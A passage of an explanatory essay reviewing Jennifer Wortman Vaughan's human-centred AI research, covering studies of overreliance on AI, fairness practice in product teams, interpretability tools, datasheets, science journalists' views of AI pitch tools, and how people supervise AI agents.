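Liao's slides include a model of reliance that Vaughan's old field would recognize. The person compares two expected utilities:

EU(rely) = PₘR − (1 − Pₘ)L

EU(not rely) = PₕR − (1 − Pₕ)L

Pₘ is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI model is right, and Pₕ is their estimate of the chance that they would be right on their own. R is the reward for being right and L is the loss for being wrong. The person relies on the AI when the first value is higher. Liao credits this account, which Vaughan did not devise, to papers that other researchers led in 2022 and 2023.

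Suppose someone thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right and gives themselves 60%. With a reward of 10 and a loss of 5, relying is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and not relying is worth 6 − 2 = 4. If the loss rises to 100, the values become −12 and −34, so relying is still better. The difference between the two values is always (Pₘ − Pₕ)(R + L), so with equal stakes the person should rely exactly when the AI seems more likely to be right than they are. Liao lists stakes among the factors that influence reliance, but in these formulas stakes can't change the decision unless they differ between the two options. For example, people might lose more by following a bad recommendation than by making their own mistake. In the first example, relying stops being better once the loss from following a wrong recommendation exceeds 20.

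The account plausibly explains several experiments. A first-person hedge may lower Pₘ, and a fluent explanation may raise it whether or not the answer is right. But almost any result will fit if researchers can assume afterwards that one of the estimates changed, so a test has to measure both. The first apartment experiment provides a weak test. People reported slightly more confidence in the simple visible model than in the complex hidden one, yet followed it no more closely. Under the account, they should have relied on it more, unless they had also become more confident in themselves. The test is weak because the gap in confidence was not significant in the second experiment, and because participants estimated a price rather than choosing whether to accept or reject the model's answer. Liao raises a similar problem with language models, since people often edit an answer or use only part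 of it.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

The formulas also leave out a third option, checking the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, a wrong one earns nothing and the AI is right 80% of the time. Relying on the AI earns 40 cents on average. A reliable check guarantees the full 50 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the effort feels equivalent to losing less than 10 cents. An explanation can make checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

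They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") took more work to follow and did not reduce overreliance at any size. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

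These findings conflict less with Vaughan's than the paper's title suggests. A line through a wall proves that the suggested exit is wrong. The apartment model's formula contained no such proof, so people had to realize for themselves that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. Most of Theta's explanations also gave people no easy way to check the answer. The exceptions were the contradictory explanations, and people agreed with fewer of the wrong answers that came with them.

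But the effort of checking does not explain everything. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect people to ignore an explanation that is hard to check and do no worse than without it, as happened with the written directions. In the apartment experiments and with Theta, however, the extra information sometimes made people more likely to accept a mistake, so something else must have been happening, such as distraction by the numbers or persuasion by fluent text. The maze explanations also always exposed the error, whereas an actual AI system may produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

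### Whether the participants cared enough

Someone paid a flat fee for a short online task has little reason to check anything. Participants earned $2.50 in the first apartment experiment and $3.75 in the Theta experiment, regardless of how many answers they got right. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze solved correctly, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. Overreliance may therefore be higher in flat-fee experiments than among people with more to lose.

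Low stakes are less of a problem for comparisons between conditions. Everyone in the first apartment experiment received the same fee, so the fee alone cannot explain why those who saw the model's workings did worse at correcting it, though higher pay might have shrunk the gap. In the maze study with bonuses, highlighted routes still reduced overreliance. The crowdwork experiments also suggest that workers on a flat fee still have some incentive to take care, since they worry that a requester will reject careless work.

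The setting may matter as much as the pay. People opened sources in 63.8% of cases when Kim and colleagues watched them use ChatGPT, but in 25.8% in the online experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, many participants checked a language model's answers even when they saw no sign of uncertainty. The medical subject may have made them careful, but the screen also displayed the checking tools prominently. When uncertain words were marked, some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others simply trusted the AI.

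## Interviews and field studies with people who build and use AI

In Vaughan's experiments, the researchers chose the task, the AI system and the mistakes it would make. This let them measure what led people to accept a wrong answer, but they couldn't learn which problems people run into in their own jobs. To study those problems, she and her colleagues interviewed people and watched them work.

### What product teams struggled with

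Vaughan, Wallach, Miroslav Dudík and Hal Daumé III hired Kenneth Holstein as an intern to help design tools such as Fairlearn, a toolkit for assessing the fairness of predictive models. He started by asking practitioners how they used such tools. Their answers were so unexpected that the team never did the design work, Wallach recalled in the Microsoft Research podcast.

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. Six product managers answered general questions for half an hour each. The other 29 people, whose jobs ranged from data collector to chief executive, spent 40 to 60 minutes going through each stage of their team's work. At each stage, the researchers asked them what they would want to know from an all-knowing oracle, so that they would describe the help they needed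 and not just what they thought possible. The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners.

Most interviewees said their teams first tried to improve the training data, whereas academic researchers had mostly treated the data as fixed and looked for better algorithms. One engineer worked on software that scores essays. To score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by these students, but such essays were rare in the data, and the engineer didn't know how to find more without paying people to score everything. Among the 21% of survey respondents (about 56 people) whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said their teams had collected more training data, making it the most common remedy.

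Fairness metrics fit many products poorly because they typically compare a model's errors or decisions across groups, and many teams didn't know which group each person belonged to. One team built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses but decided not to use it. A data scientist on the team called it "buggy". Knowing a school's overall demographics didn't solve the problem either, because only its gifted students might use the product.

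Teams working on other products faced questions they couldn't settle with a metric. One team's image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men, but when the team tested ways to change this, many users thought it unethical for the company to manipulate the results. Another team's captioning system often labeled female doctors as nurses. The team solved this by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional", which required no new algorithm.

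Interviews are a good way to discover such problems. If a problem affects a tenth of practitioners, a random sample of 35 has about a 97% chance of including someone who has it. Holstein and colleagues' sample was not random, though. They recruited through personal contacts and approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and many people declined because they feared bad publicity. Those who agreed may have cared unusually strongly about fairness. This makes the obstacles they described more convincing, since less motivated teams would probably face them too, but the interviews can't show how common each obstacle is. The survey reached more people, but also through contacts and online groups, so its finding that 36% of respondents said their teams did not prioritize fairness at all can't be applied to the whole industry.

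### Faults that data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues, including Vaughan and Wallach, tested whether tools that show what a model has learned help people find problems in the data. They first asked six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into a task based on 1994 US census data and watched eleven other data scientists explore it. The model in the task predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year.

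Six of the eleven used a tool based on generalized additive models, which calculate a separate effect for each input and add the effects up, so people can see each one on a chart. Five used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit fairly among people who worked together.

| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Participants who identified it |
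|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data that has gone out of date | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
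| Too few examples for debugging | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

The false ages made the model's predictions jump at 38. Someone who sees that spike on a chart can suspect the data or invent a reason why 38-year-olds earn so much. Vaughan told Radical AI that participants tended to justify what they saw, and that simply having an explanation made them trust the model more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, respondents leaned toward deploying the model even when the researchers had made the explanations nonsensical, though more experienced respondents did so less.

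The sessions show that trained users can miss a fault that a tool puts in front of them, but eleven people are too few to estimate how often this happens. Four of the 11 noticed the false ages. Even if they had been a random sample of data scientists, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 69% of all data scientists noticing. Everyone in the sessions also had a tool, so the counts can't show whether the tools helped or hurt.

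*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of experience more closely. Kaur was a co-author, so this follow-up is not a fully independent check. Twelve experts and eleven novices used SHAP to explore data about the Titanic's passengers. The novices followed the charts, which put them at risk of overreliance, while the experts started with their own hypotheses and used the charts selectively. The novices still scored higher on ten questions about the data and model (80.9% against 74.2%), but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had already excluded a first round of recruits, who had scored well on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of them turned out to know much less, and they were using generative AI during the study.

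### Datasheets and how people fill them in

Vaughan, Timnit Gebru and five co-authors first presented *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018 and published it in full in 2021. The paper proposes a standard way to document datasets. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labeled the data, what uses it suits, and how they will distribute and maintain it. They can warn later users, for example, that they filled in missing ages with an average.

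Vaughan told Radical AI that answering the questions can help creators notice assumptions and biases while there is still time to fix them, and that the answers help other people judge whether the data suits their needs. She said that without a written record, much of this information gets lost within a couple of months.

In a 2022 study of data documentation, Amy Heger, Vaughan and three co-authors examined how well this works. They interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet. Participants mostly documented their data ad hoc. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, and they often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and to be automated as much as possible. Automation would save time on facts such as a dataset's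 size, but creators who don't answer the questions themselves may never notice their own assumptions.

When critics said that this kind of work was not research or not computer science, Vaughan replied that the most important open problems in machine learning concern people and processes. Datasheets address a process problem, as does an AI fairness checklist she helped develop. But an important problem is not necessarily a research problem, so the Heger study answers the critics better. It treated a form of documentation as a proposal that could fail and found places where it did.

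### From research to company policy

Vaughan led a companywide working group on transparency within Aether, Microsoft's responsible AI initiative. The group dealt with interpretability, datasheets and transparency notes. Wallach became co-chair of a similar group on fairness in early 2018. In the podcast, Vaughan said that she and Wallach had helped shape Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and that their research was "feeding directly into company policy". In 2020 she said that Microsoft had published transparency notes for some of its products, and by December 2025 she said that it released them with all of its products.

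These are two employees' accounts of their own influence. They are credible evidence that researchers had a formal role in making policy, but they don't link particular rules to particular studies or show whether transparency notes change what customers do. An outside researcher could check whether customers read the notes and whether those who do are less likely to use a product for something it does badly.

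Vaughan is wary of strict general rules for transparency, and some of Holstein's interviewees gave reasons for similar caution about fairness. One said that each fairness problem had nuances that made a general test difficult. Others wanted more standardization, and one pointed out that teams had a checklist for accuracy but nothing like it for fairness. Holstein and colleagues recommended resources for particular fields, such as machine translation, which would give teams guidance without requiring the same test everywhere.

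Vaughan also chooses her words with builders in mind. She tries to avoid "ethics" because it leads some people into philosophy and makes others defensive, insisting that they are already ethical or that ethics is not their job. "Responsible AI" sounds more agreeable to them, and she finds it easier to break down into principles such as fairness and safety, though she admits that people could debate the meaning of fairness for hours. However, a company can adopt an uncontroversial term without committing to anything specific.

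### How much science journalists would hand over

The spread of generative AI gave Vaughan another group to study, professionals who might use it for work they care about. Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, interviewed 20 science journalists, all current or former freelancers, for 60 to 80 minutes each. Vaughan was one of the four authors. The interviews were about pitches, the short proposals that freelancers send to editors in the hope of selling a story. The researchers wanted to know how AI tools would affect journalists' agency, meaning their control over their decisions and their ability to work in line with their professional values. They showed each journalist mock-ups of four tools:

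- **Pitch Assist**, a chatbot for research, ideas, drafts and feedback
- **Pitch Refine**, which offers set tasks such as reworking an opening or suggesting people to interview
- **Pitch Critic**, which flags possible problems with accuracy, clarity and bias in the journalist's own text
- **Pitch Suggest**, which finds editors looking for stories on topics that interest the journalist, then drafts a pitch

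Ten journalists ranked Pitch Critic first. Five chose Pitch Suggest, more for its help with finding information, such as what editors were looking for, than for its drafts. Without their reasons, these rankings could have been mistaken for support for automatic drafting.

Most of the journalists were happy for AI to search for things, as long as they decided what to use. Nearly all of them rejected AI-generated text for the main parts of a pitch. Many said they worked out what a story was about by writing the first draft. One worried that an idea from a machine would seem like the correct answer and crowd out other possibilities. Another said checking an AI draft against a scientific study was "way harder" than reading the study and writing a pitch from scratch, in which case the tool would not save time.

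However, some journalists would accept an AI draft if they were exhausted, expected a rejection or had a routine story based on a press release. Others wanted to keep tasks that most people would gladly give up, such as finding the right publication, because they enjoyed them. Nishal and colleagues therefore recommend letting each journalist choose which tasks a tool helps with.

They also worry about skills. One journalist said that AI feedback on what a publication wants is a good shortcut for someone who already knows how to work that out. People learn this by reading a publication's stories and pitching to it. A beginner who always takes the shortcut may never learn enough to recognize bad feedback.

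This is a reasonable prediction, but one round of interviews can't test it. The journalists reacted to mock-ups and did not use the tools on real pitches, so they could only say what they expected to do. Freelancers also have less secure incomes than staff writers and more freedom to choose their stories, which may make them more tempted by AI and more protective of their craft. The interviews are better evidence of what journalists value. The researchers identified nine values, including autonomy, a distinctive voice, efficiency and good relationships with editors. Nishal and colleagues suggest following journalists for longer to see whether their skills and values change.

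### AI that deepens thought

Vaughan took up these concerns in a keynote, *Can Generative AI Deepen Our Own Thinking?*, at the Women in Machine Learning workshop in December 2025. She had co-founded the workshop, but she wrote on Bluesky that this was her first research talk there. In the abstract, she lists overreliance, loss of agency, less innovation, lost skills and fewer opportunities for joy at work as risks of depending on AI. She would like AI to help people grow, think more deeply and stay in control of their own decisions. She calls her experiments on reliance and the journalist study "very tiny steps" toward that goal.

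The evidence for these risks is uneven. Vaughan told Wallach that she began with overreliance because it is relatively easy to measure, at least in the short term. Her evidence on agency and joy comes from interviews about what people fear losing. As an example of lost skills, she mentions pilots who depend on autopilot, and she believes AI is starting to have a similar effect in many fields. Showing this would require measuring people's critical thinking over long periods, which she lists as work still to do. She also wants practical principles for people who build and use AI systems.

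AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, which makes it harder for people to stay in control because they may have to judge a long series of actions as well as a final answer. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, a December 2024 Microsoft technical report by Gagan Bansal, Vaughan and six co-authors, describes twelve problems in passing information between people and agents. Vaughan gave a talk in October 2025 on how interpretability researchers could help solve such problems.

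In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) draws on her work on reliance to discuss how people supervise AI agents. He argues that a person who approves an agent's action because the explanation sounds good may not have understood the action at all. He cites the finding by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues that sources and inconsistencies help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because they give people something to check. He proposes that agents record what would have changed each important decision. For example, if an agent records that it kept the newer of two versions of a program because the older one depends on a feature that no longer exists, a reviewer can look at the older version to see whether that is true. Lumbroso's main examples come from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations, so an experiment would be needed to find out whether such records help supervisors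 catch more mistakes.
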